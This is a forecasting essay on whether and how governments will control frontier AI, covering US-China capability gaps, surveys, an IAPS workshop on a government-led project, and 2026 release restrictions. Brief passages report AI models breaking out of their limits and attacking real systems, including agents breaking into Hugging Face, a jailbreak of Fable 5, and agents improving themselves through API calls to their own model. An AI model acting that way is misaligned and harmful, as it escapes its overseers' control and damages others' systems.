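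Even a small chance of war should affect forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a war that would delay it by three years. This makes her average date only about four months later, and her most likely date might not change. But it makes a very late arrival much more likely, so she should give a wider range of dates. She should also estimate the chance of a blockade separately from that of an invasion, since a blockade could cut off chips without troops landing.

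### What the trend implies for forecasts

Forecasters can use the measured gap to check predictions about Chinese models. Sentinel, for example, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. The best American score was 154.0 in November 2025. If it rises 14 points a year, it will reach about 172.7 in March 2027. With a seven-month lag, the best Chinese model would be about eight points behind, at about 164.5. With a nine-month lag, it would still score about 162.

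On these assumptions, China would miss the target only if its lag grew to about 11 months. The lag has been that long before (Epoch AI's maximum is 14 months), and the November rule makes it more likely to happen again. Sentinel's forecast therefore looks reasonable, though perhaps slightly low. Because the target is fixed, China could pass it while falling further behind the United States.

### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

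Trend lines are of little use for questions about the next decade. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026. The survey received 362 responses, mostly from CFR members and people connected with partner institutes abroad. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI.

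Respondents moved a slider from 0 (only two or three actors could build frontier systems in 2035) to 100 (dozens could do so independently). They split almost evenly, with 46% on the concentrated side and 54% on the other. Only 10% chose between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a future that few of them expected. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have disagreed about whether more computing power will keep producing better models, or may have interpreted the question in different ways.

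The second explanation is quite plausible, because the question did not say whether an actor was a company or a country. By September 2026, four American companies had models that Artificial Analysis ranked above the best Chinese one. Someone counting companies would have thought the frontier was already more crowded than the survey's lowest setting, while someone counting countries would have seen two actors at most. A future in which three American companies led would also get the same score as one in which the United States and China shared the lead.

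The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age, from 61% of those aged 35 to 49 to 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. About 57% of respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so the slight majority for a wide spread depended on the oldest group, which was also the largest. There is no reason to assume that older or younger respondents forecast better, but the 54% figure would be a weak basis for a prediction.

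CFR also asked how seven events within the next three years would change these expectations. More than 60% of respondents thought that nationalizing a leading laboratory would concentrate frontier capabilities, and more than 65% thought that an open-source release that matched the best models would spread them. If the United States and China came into conflict, 53% expected capabilities to become more concentrated, and the same share expected international rules to fragment. Brandt and Segal suspect that respondents imagined both governments investing more and guarding their results more closely.

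CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for the survey, describes the conflict as a "military conflict or acute crisis", which includes a stand-off over Taiwan in which every chip factory keeps working. A war that destroyed those factories might concentrate capability for a different reason, because only developers with large existing stocks of chips could continue. The nationalization item also covers a laboratory under "direct state control" and does not specify which country's government takes it over.

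A government takeover in Washington and one in Beijing could have opposite effects on the American lead, even if both left fewer independent developers. CFR did not ask how likely either takeover was, so its answers show which way the lead would be expected to change, but not how much a forecaster should already adjust for that change. To work that out, she also needs the probability that a government will take control.

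## Will a government take charge of the leading AI project?

A government can influence an AI project without owning it, so a forecast of state control depends on how the forecaster defines control. The Pentagon already buys AI models, but few people would say it controls the companies that make them. Many more would say so if it could halt a training run and had the right to keep the finished model. A workshop that used roughly this second standard estimated a 34% chance of a US government-led project.

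### From customer to government laboratory

These are seven forms of state involvement, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Form | What the state can decide | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What to buy and what to use it for, within the contract | What to train, and whom to sell to |
| Shareholder | Its votes at shareholder meetings, and sometimes a veto over certain decisions | Nearly everything else |
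| Leader of a consortium | Who takes part, and when the joint project starts or stops | Any work outside the joint project |
| Sole client of a contractor | What the system must do, when work starts or stops, and how the state uses the result | Staff, methods and daily decisions |
| Legal compulsion | The same, even if the company would rather refuse | Methods, and the right to go to court |
| Owner | Also who runs the company and what it sells to the public | Nothing that the state wants to decide itself |
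| Government laboratory | The research programme and staff from the beginning | Nothing, unless a private firm operates the laboratory |

The order is only rough. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Two months earlier, it had obtained a "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel, which lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters. That one share gives the government more say over specific decisions than its Intel stake does. Neither company develops leading AI models.

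A contract can also be hard to distinguish from compulsion. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which ran the workshop, still calls a company a contractor if it freely signs a contract and the government later uses the Act to speed up the work. IAPS calls it compulsion only if the government forced the original contract on the company. Behind-the-scenes pressure that persuades a company to sign doesn't count.

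### How the workshop defined a government-led project

IAPS set two tests. The government must decide whether and when development starts or stops, and it must acquire the finished model so that the government can choose how to use it. Official authority is enough for the first test, even if a company does all the training. The company may also keep a copy of the model.

Suppose the White House gets daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but lets the company release the model as planned. The project fails the second test because the government never acquires the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses would fail the first test because the government would have no say over the training. Being a customer or ordinary shareholder does not meet the standard, but the other five forms in the table above can.

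For the workshop, IAPS defined advanced AI as a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and finding new model designs, which it called AIR-10. The definition leaves out faster chip design and larger training runs. IAPS preferred it to terms such as "transformative AI", which it found too vague to forecast. In principle, judges could compare what some teams achieve in ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 with what others achieve in one week with the new system, without knowing which team produced which work. Because such a test might never happen, a panel of experts could decide instead.

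Participants then estimated the chance that a US government-led project builds AIR-10, assuming that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. This forecast is conditional, so a forecaster who answers 34% and sees a 50% chance that the United States develops AIR-10 first by that date gives a 17% chance that both happen.

### The workshop and its result

Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the report for IAPS, listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

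Participants met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). They first gave their forecasts and reasons in private. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts, which IAPS averaged. IDEA is based on the older Delphi method, in which experts are supposed to reach a consensus, but here participants could continue to disagree.

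The average was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. Each group was so small that the choice of one or two participants could account for much of that gap.

Participants also gave a 90% interval for their estimate, which is unusual when the estimate is itself a probability. IAPS told them to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information, and to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the forecaster's answer. The intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average, which shows how unsure a typical participant was about her own estimate.

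The discussion barely changed the forecasts. Initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in final ones, and the average interval grew slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. IAPS concluded that the uncertainty is hard to resolve, although three hours is also a short time to change an expert's mind. There is also little evidence that methods like this work over decades, for which IAPS cites two studies of the Delphi method.

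Three participants argued that national security concerns could lead the government to act, especially if China came close to matching American AI. A forecaster who expects the gap between the two countries to close should therefore consider a government-led project more likely.

On the other side, four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, because of its market principles or its lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Three expected the government to acquire the system only after a company had built it. In that case, the answer to the workshop's question would be no, even if the government took full control a month later. The 34% is therefore lower than the chance that the US government will at some point control very powerful AI.

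### Which form a project would take

Participants divided the 34% among five forms. The figures in brackets show how many of them gave each reason:

| Form | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government need not pick a winner (4) | Rival companies may work together badly (2) |
| Private contractor | 9% | Companies may want money, legal protection and a say in the project (2) | The government would have to pick a winner (2) |
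| Government laboratory | 4% | It could ban private work on AGI and hire the staff (1) | Its laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power (4) |
| Nationalized company | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action (1) | The public and lobbyists would probably object (3) |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | It would be a quick response to a military rival's advance (5) | The political climate is against it (3) |

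The consortium leads partly because it is defined broadly. Any project with two or more laboratories counts, whoever owns them, so even a merger of two nationalized companies would qualify. A consortium might also need less money from Congress. One participant pointed out that the government could coordinate companies that were already paying for their own research, whereas most other forms would require a large appropriation.

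The definition of nationalization is very narrow by comparison. The government has to take over while a company is building AIR-10 and finish the work in a government laboratory. If it nationalizes the company before the project begins, the result counts as a government laboratory, and a takeover after the project doesn't count at all. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that the US government will ever nationalize an AI company. But it does suggest that surveys limited to nationalization, like the one by the Council on Foreign Relations, leave out the forms of government control that these participants considered most likely.

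Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the Department of Energy, would make most of the decisions in a government-led project. The policy experts averaged 53% and the forecasters 40%. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control, again assuming the United States builds AIR-10 first by 2035.

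Four participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for such a project, so a security agency would probably house it. Three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget. The reasons against military control included the Department of Energy's supercomputers and the risk of excluding foreign researchers, on whom the leading companies depend. Historical precedent more strongly suggests military control, with an average of 77% across the past technologies that IAPS studied, but IAPS had not yet calculated this figure when the participants met.

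### What past technologies suggest

To provide a base rate, IAPS collected 35 American technologies and checked whether a government-led project had produced each one. It sorted them into five classes, each of which shares something with AIR-10:

| Class | What belongs in it | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult goals that a serious field was trying to reach | 63% |
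| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | Historically important, widely cited American models | 23% |

A forecaster who thinks of AIR-10 as the next AI model would start at 23%, while one who thinks of it as the next Manhattan Project would start at 78%. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the data can't show which matters more.

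The estimate also depends on how the classes are combined. The simple average of the five rates is 52%. IAPS gave its participants a tool that instead estimates how much each feature, such as high cost, changes the chance of government leadership, then predicts that chance for a technology with all five features. With equal weights, the tool's estimate is 59%, but the 90% interval is very wide, from 21% to 88%.

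An earlier count using data from Anderson-Samways found a much lower rate. It covered about 28 important inventions between 1880 and 2023, and classed an invention as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. By this measure, the government controlled 28% of them. Inventions with several developers received partial scores, so the electronic computer scored a third. The laser scored zero and the first synthetic virus scored one.

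Much of the difference comes from which inventions each count includes. The earlier count includes foreign inventions such as the car, which Karl Benz patented in Germany in 1886 and the US government could hardly have controlled. It therefore estimates how often the US government controls an important invention from any country. IAPS excluded technologies developed abroad or internationally, which fits its assumption that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States.

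Splitting the earlier data changes the rate again:

| Inventions counted | Cases | Controlled by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| Expensive (at least $1 billion, scaled to today's economy) | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 24% |

If AGI will be expensive to build, the expensive cases should count for more. Counting each of them three times raises the overall rate from 28% to about 31%. But there are only eight expensive cases, so reclassifying one would change their rate by more than 12 percentage points. The government controlled more inventions during the wars and the Cold War, but these took up most of the years from 1914 to 1991, so something else about that period may explain the difference.

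The two counts also classify the Manhattan Project differently. IAPS describes it as a consortium, while the earlier count treats it as work inside the government, because the people who built the bomb mainly worked for the state. In the earlier count, contractors working for the US government completed only 6% of all the inventions, and the government itself completed 22%. IAPS found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms. Forecasters can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how a project would be organised, depending on which count they use, even though the histories overlap.

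The megaproject rate is probably too high for AI. Governments have usually led very expensive projects because nobody else could pay for them, and private companies are already paying for the largest AI models. The rate for past AI developments may be too low, because most of those models had little military value. The workshop's 34% is between these two rates, although the participants didn't calculate it with a formula. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates because of the historical data, and three of them mentioned the megaprojects.

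### Two older forecasts on Metaculus

In Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, forecasters estimate the chance that the developer will belong to a nationalized body. On 31 December 2024, the community prediction was 12%, from 69 forecasters. Most of the workshop's 34% comes from consortia, contractors and compulsion, which leave companies in private hands, so the closest equivalent to the Metaculus figure is the workshop's 8% for a government laboratory or a nationalized company. The Metaculus question also covers every country, so a nationalized Chinese developer would count.

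IAPS cites a broader 2025 Metaculus forecast, which gave a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. This disagreement is harder to attribute to differences between the questions, although this question, too, covers a different technology and does not assume that the United States comes first.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was 19 May 2028, as of 30 December 2024. The 71 forecasters gave a 25% chance of a launch before October 2025 and a 25% chance that it would come after December 2038 or never, including 18.5% for after 2049 or never.

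A forecast like this goes out of date even if no project begins. If forecasters had spread their probability evenly between those dates, they would have given about a 35% chance of a launch by October 2026. If no project has begun by then, the remaining 65% has to be scaled up to 100%, which moves the median to about 2035. Anyone who still quotes 2028 as the current forecast would therefore need a reason, such as recent political news, to think a project has become more likely since.

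Few people on Metaculus have forecast nationalization more recently. In June 2026, only three people had answered its question on whether the state would nationalize any of several named AI companies before 2030. Prediction markets also have questions about nationalization, which define it in different ways.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The best-known prediction of a government project is much bolder than any of these forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in his 2024 essay *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

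He expected the leading laboratories to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, without the government seizing them. He thought they might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and that their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He also expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

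His reasoning is mostly about what officials will do once they believe superintelligence is close. He argues that they will see it as a decisive weapon, will not leave it to the head of a start-up, and will conclude that no company can protect its models from Chinese spies on its own. He compares this change to the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States went from doing very little to shutting down and spending more than 10% of GDP.

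His other comparison, the atomic bomb, shows how slowly this can happen. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not start until December 1941. If a similar two-year delay followed the first serious warning about AI, a company could finish AIR-10 before the government project had properly begun. Aschenbrenner says the timing is uncertain and the government might not react until AI systems are already rapidly improving themselves.

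Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to score because "some form" could cover a large defence contract. A forecaster could more easily check its details, such as whether two of the leading companies have merged their research under federal direction, whether Congress has approved at least $1 trillion for chips and power, and whether the core researchers work at a government-secured site. None of these had happened by early October 2026, but his deadline was still more than two years away.

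### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems, to push the government into action. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents in which AI models broke out of the limits set for them and attacked real computer systems. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing, state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and campaigners called for a federal investigation. None of these demands would have given the government control of a training run.

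The Pentagon meanwhile became more eager to buy AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, a presidential memorandum directed it to bring leading models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. These steps increased the government's use of AI without giving it authority over how companies develop their models.

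The dispute with Anthropic showed that a government, as a customer, can take its business elsewhere but can't make a company accept its terms. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that contract negotiations broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance.

During the dispute, there was talk of using the Defense Production Act to compel the supply of an existing model on the Pentagon's terms. Even a successful order of this kind would not have created a government-led project under the workshop's definition, which also requires the government to control the model's development. But it would have weakened three participants' argument that the political climate ruled out compulsion.

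The Genesis Mission looks more like a government project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI platform. The mission is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, and it leaves the leading general-purpose models with the companies. It could still make a project at the national laboratories easier later, because it gives them practice in running large AI systems. Four of the workshop's participants had named the laboratories' weakness as the main obstacle to such a project.

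In October 2026, shortly after technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The administration had begun to use "super intelligence" as its term for AI, so the name does not imply a project to build superintelligence. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and to recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the federal response under existing powers.

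Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not work as an AI research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. The force fits none of the seven forms of involvement. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

The choice of Clayton is slight evidence that an intelligence agency would play a large role in any later project. The report, due around the beginning of February 2027, should be more informative. A recommendation to coordinate research across companies would make a consortium more likely, while one that covered only incident reporting would barely change the forecast.

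None of these steps passes both of the workshop's tests, and it is hard to say whether together they should raise or lower the 34%. The government became more involved and talked more openly about compulsion, but every year without a project leaves less time to organise one before AIR-10 arrives. Lack of time was one of the two most common objections in the workshop.

### The views of national security practitioners

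Officials would have to design and run a government-led project, so their views are useful evidence about what the government might attempt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so people who already thought AI was important are probably overrepresented.

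The survey had no question on whether the government would or should take over an AI company, so the closest evidence comes from the open-ended answers. Many respondents complained that the government lacks technical experts and depends on companies whose claims it can't check. Several preferred that government and industry share information, and rejected a "Manhattan Project" model because they thought it would make the government even more dependent on a few firms.

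The workshop participants thought a lack of expertise might keep the government from starting a project at all, whereas the practitioners worried that a project could go ahead and leave the companies in charge in practice. For example, a contract might give officials the formal authority to stop a training run, but they might not understand the results well enough to know when to stop it. Such a project would pass both of IAPS's tests on paper.

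Few respondents also supported the kind of system such a project would probably build. When asked which type of AI the country should develop first, only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Narrow systems with high autonomy and general systems with low autonomy each got 28%, and narrow systems with low autonomy got 22%. A project to build AIR-10 might need a system that could do a lot of research by itself, although a narrow research system could also meet the definition.

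Their complaints about speed fit the view that the government would act too late. When asked about the most significant gaps in defenses against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and industry. Yet their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields was 2032, which would leave more time than some of the workshop's participants expected. AIR-10 could arrive earlier, because a system can speed up AI research without matching people at everything else.

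*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey. Chaudhry says policymakers should look for steps the executive can take without waiting for Congress. Officials who follow this advice will find it easier to coordinate companies or use existing contracts than to pay for a new laboratory. The survey closed just before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it can't show whether the attack made practitioners more willing to accept central control.

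### State control in China

The workshop's two tests are harder to apply in China, where the state has more ways to influence companies that remain private. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. Since 2021, a state-backed investor has held 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. Funds linked to several city governments invested in Z.ai in 2025.

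The Chinese military is also a customer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of its procurement documents, which found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites.

These powers let officials block a product, demand information and sit in on board meetings. They are not evidence that officials decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba starts a training run, or that the state acquires the finished models for its own use. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek still compete with each other and publish many of their models, which would be unlikely if they were part of a single secret project. By the standard the workshop used for the United States, China did not have a visible government-led project by October 2026 either.

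The Chinese Communist Party could order a company to stop work on a model or hand it over without passing a law or signing a contract, and outsiders might not hear of it for years. A forecast should therefore estimate separately whether a project exists and whether it has been discovered. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that China will start a secret project by 2030, and a 50% chance that the press will have reported it by then if it exists. Ignoring false reports, she should give only a 15% chance to a question that depends on press reports. If no such report has appeared by 2030, her estimate that a secret project exists should fall from 30% to about 18% (0.15 / 0.85).

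News of a Chinese project would also change the forecast for an American one. Five of the workshop's 11 participants thought a military rival's progress would make legal compulsion more likely, and Aschenbrenner expected a large Chinese effort to help prompt the US government to act. This effect depends on whether American officials believe a Chinese project exists, so even a false report could make an American one more likely.

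## Government limits on AI and agreements between countries

A government can restrain AI developers without running them by limiting the computing power used to train a model, deciding whether a company may release it, or restricting who may use it. Forecasters think some limits are much more likely than others. In mid-2026, a panel of experts saw an even chance that a major Western government would restrict a model's release by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI before 2029.

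### Limits on training, release and use

Each kind of limit has different effects on pace and safety:

| What the government limits | Likely effects at home | Likely effects abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Training (no run above a set size) | The most capable systems arrive later, which leaves more time for safety research | Rivals without a limit can catch up, and a closer race may make everyone less careful |
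| Release (no public access without permission) | The public can't misuse the model, but its developer can still use it for research | Foreign customers wait too, and rivals have no answers to copy |
| Use (no access for some groups, such as foreigners) | Most domestic work continues, but foreign researchers may lose access | Customers turn to other suppliers, who earn more money to develop their own models |

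Only a limit on training prevents a dangerous system from existing. If a model doubles the speed of its developer's research, a six-month ban on release would let that developer make a year's worth of progress before anyone else could use the model. The ban would also keep the model away from outside researchers who might find its faults. But a company that can't sell its best model earns less, which could slow its work on the next one.

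A government can act effectively on an open-weight model only until its release. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies or check the users' nationality.

### The panel's forecast of a restricted release

In a survey of its expert panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

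These figures suggest a fairly steady chance from year to year. If no government has restricted a release by 2028, the chance that one will by 2030 is 25 / 75, or 33%, which is about 18% a year. If none has by 2030, the chance over the next four years is 25 / 50, or 50%, which is about 16% a year. The experts as a group therefore didn't expect one particular law or model to determine whether a government restricts a release.

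Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public as evidence that AI systems were already dangerous enough for governments to act. They also thought the EU might act first, under powers that took effect in August 2026. Panelists who expected a later date argued that governments don't need to step in if companies hold back dangerous models voluntarily. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a technology and rarely stop a company from publishing it.

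### The order of 12 June 2026

Two days after the survey closed, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control order covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order required the company to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

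CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found the technique and that the government believed it gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) described a wider worry that military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

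Anthropic objected that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants it to rest on a law with a fair and open procedure. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, and the government did not publish its evidence.

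In late June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on the release of future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the company also added a safeguard against the jailbreak and the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the controls.

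An interruption of less than three weeks probably had little direct effect on the pace of AI development. The promises about future models could matter more, because they give officials a regular say in Anthropic's releases. The order also showed foreign companies that the US government could cut off their access to an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to use open-weight Chinese models instead.

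The order did not resolve the panel's question as yes. The question was about a model's first release, but both models were already public, and the institute decided that an order to withdraw existing models did not count.

### Did the request to OpenAI count?

In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had tried to limit a leading model before its public release.

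OpenAI agreed to a White House request to limit the release of its next model. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a memo in which Sam Altman, the company's head, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly that this shouldn't become the usual procedure, and hoped to release the model widely within weeks.

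The government had asked for a limited first release because of what the model could do, but had not ordered one. The Forecasting Research Institute described its criterion as a directive that restricts a system's release, and said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 met that standard. A voluntary arrangement probably doesn't meet it. No binding order against an unreleased model seems to have become public by late November 2026, so the question was probably still open.

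The case supports both sides of the panel's disagreement. It shows that American officials are willing to intervene before a release, which makes a binding order more likely. But the White House got what it wanted without such an order. If companies keep agreeing to these requests, governments could control many releases for years and the question would still resolve as no.

### Binding and voluntary limits

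The EU has the clearest legal power over releases. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is far above this threshold and Qwen3 is below it. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. Since August 2026, Article 93 has let the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

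These powers cover only the European market. An American company could launch its model at home first and in Europe later, which would delay access for Europeans without slowing research much. If the model was already on sale in the United States, a European restriction might not count under the panel's question.

American states have mainly required AI developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, chiefly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law caps the size of training runs. The laws could improve safety by revealing problems early, but they slow AI development only if a company delays a model to meet its own published plan.

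President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that asked developers to submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government had not yet set up the review process when it approached OpenAI. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. Its effect on the pace of AI development depends on whether an auditor who finds a problem can delay a release or only report it.

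### What a cap on American training would cost

On 4 June 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 39.9% chance that the United States will restrict computing capacity before 2050. A related question, whether it would do so before 2026, had resolved as no. Twelve forecasters had also estimated that AI systems would be able to develop AI software in April 2027 without such a restriction and in July 2028 with one. The 15-month difference can't be scored as a forecast of the policy's effect, because the restriction never happened, but it gives a rough idea of how much delay the forecasters associated with it.

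A cap would slow American developers, and *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question about how much of the American lead over China it would cost. The answer can be calculated in orders of magnitude, with the largest training run in each country:

lead = log₁₀(largest American run) − log₁₀(largest Chinese run)

loss = lead without the cap − lead with the cap

The numbers in this example are invented. Without a cap, the largest American run in some future year uses 10²⁸ operations and the largest Chinese run uses 10²⁷, so the lead is 28 − 27 = 1 order of magnitude. The United States then caps its own runs at 10²⁷, and the loss depends on how China responds:

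| China's response | Largest Chinese run | American lead | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It speeds up to take first place | 3 × 10²⁷ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| It carries on as before | 10²⁷ | 0 | 1 |
| It slows down a little | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It sets a much stricter cap of its own | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means that the cap increases the American lead. This could happen if Chinese leaders took the American cap as evidence that large runs were dangerous and reacted more strongly than Washington had. A forecaster shouldn't rule this out, even though it isn't the most likely response. If she gives the four responses probabilities of 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%, her expected loss is 0.75 orders of magnitude (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.125 − 0.075), compared with 1 if she had assumed that China would carry on as before.

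The largest training run is also an imperfect measure of what a country can build, since Qwen3 came close to Grok 4 with a far smaller run. A loss of 0.75 orders of magnitude might therefore reduce the United States' lead only slightly. A cap on single runs also doesn't limit a company's total computing power. Developers could use the rest for more experiments or for running finished models longer on each problem, and either would reduce the delay.

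The race model makes the effect on safety harder to judge. A smaller lead gives American developers a reason to take fewer precautions, but a system built under the cap may be less dangerous. If a run of 10²⁷ operations produced a system that nobody could lose control of, a tie at that level would be safer than a large American lead at 10²⁸.

### Policy forecasts from a 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop in 2023 to identify which policies would most reduce the risk from AI systems that escape human control. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and subject experts. On average, only five or six answered each question, so the median answers are weak evidence.

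They started from four imagined worlds in 2030, including one with a lasting pause and one in which an international body owned the only superintelligent system. They then looked for developments that would lead to each world and policies that could influence those developments. The forecasts covered whether an event such as an accident would bring about a policy, and whether that policy would prevent something worse.

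Participants expected few of the policies to happen soon:

| US policy | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing capacity | 15% | 2027 |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 15% | 2026 |
| Compulsory software on chips to track their use | 7% | 2028 |
| Limits on models' access to their own APIs | 7% | 2027 |
| Limits on API access together with export controls on models | 5% | 2027 |

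Participants worried that an AI agent could use an API, the connection through which one program sends requests to another, to call copies of its own model and improve the software around it, known as a wrapper. They estimated a 90% chance of this kind of self-improvement without limits on API access and a 67% chance with them. Their estimate fell to 60% if there were also export controls making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful American models.

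Taken at face value, these medians suggest that limits on API access alone would do little. The limits have a 7% chance of happening, including a 5% chance that they happen alongside export controls. The cases with both policies contribute 0.05 × 60 = 3 percentage points to the chance of self-improvement, out of 0.07 × 67 = 4.7 for all cases with API limits. The other 1.7 points come from the 2% of cases with API limits alone, which implies about an 85% chance of self-improvement in those cases, only slightly below 90%. However, the medians may come from different people, so this result is as likely to reflect an inconsistency as a real opinion about the two policies.

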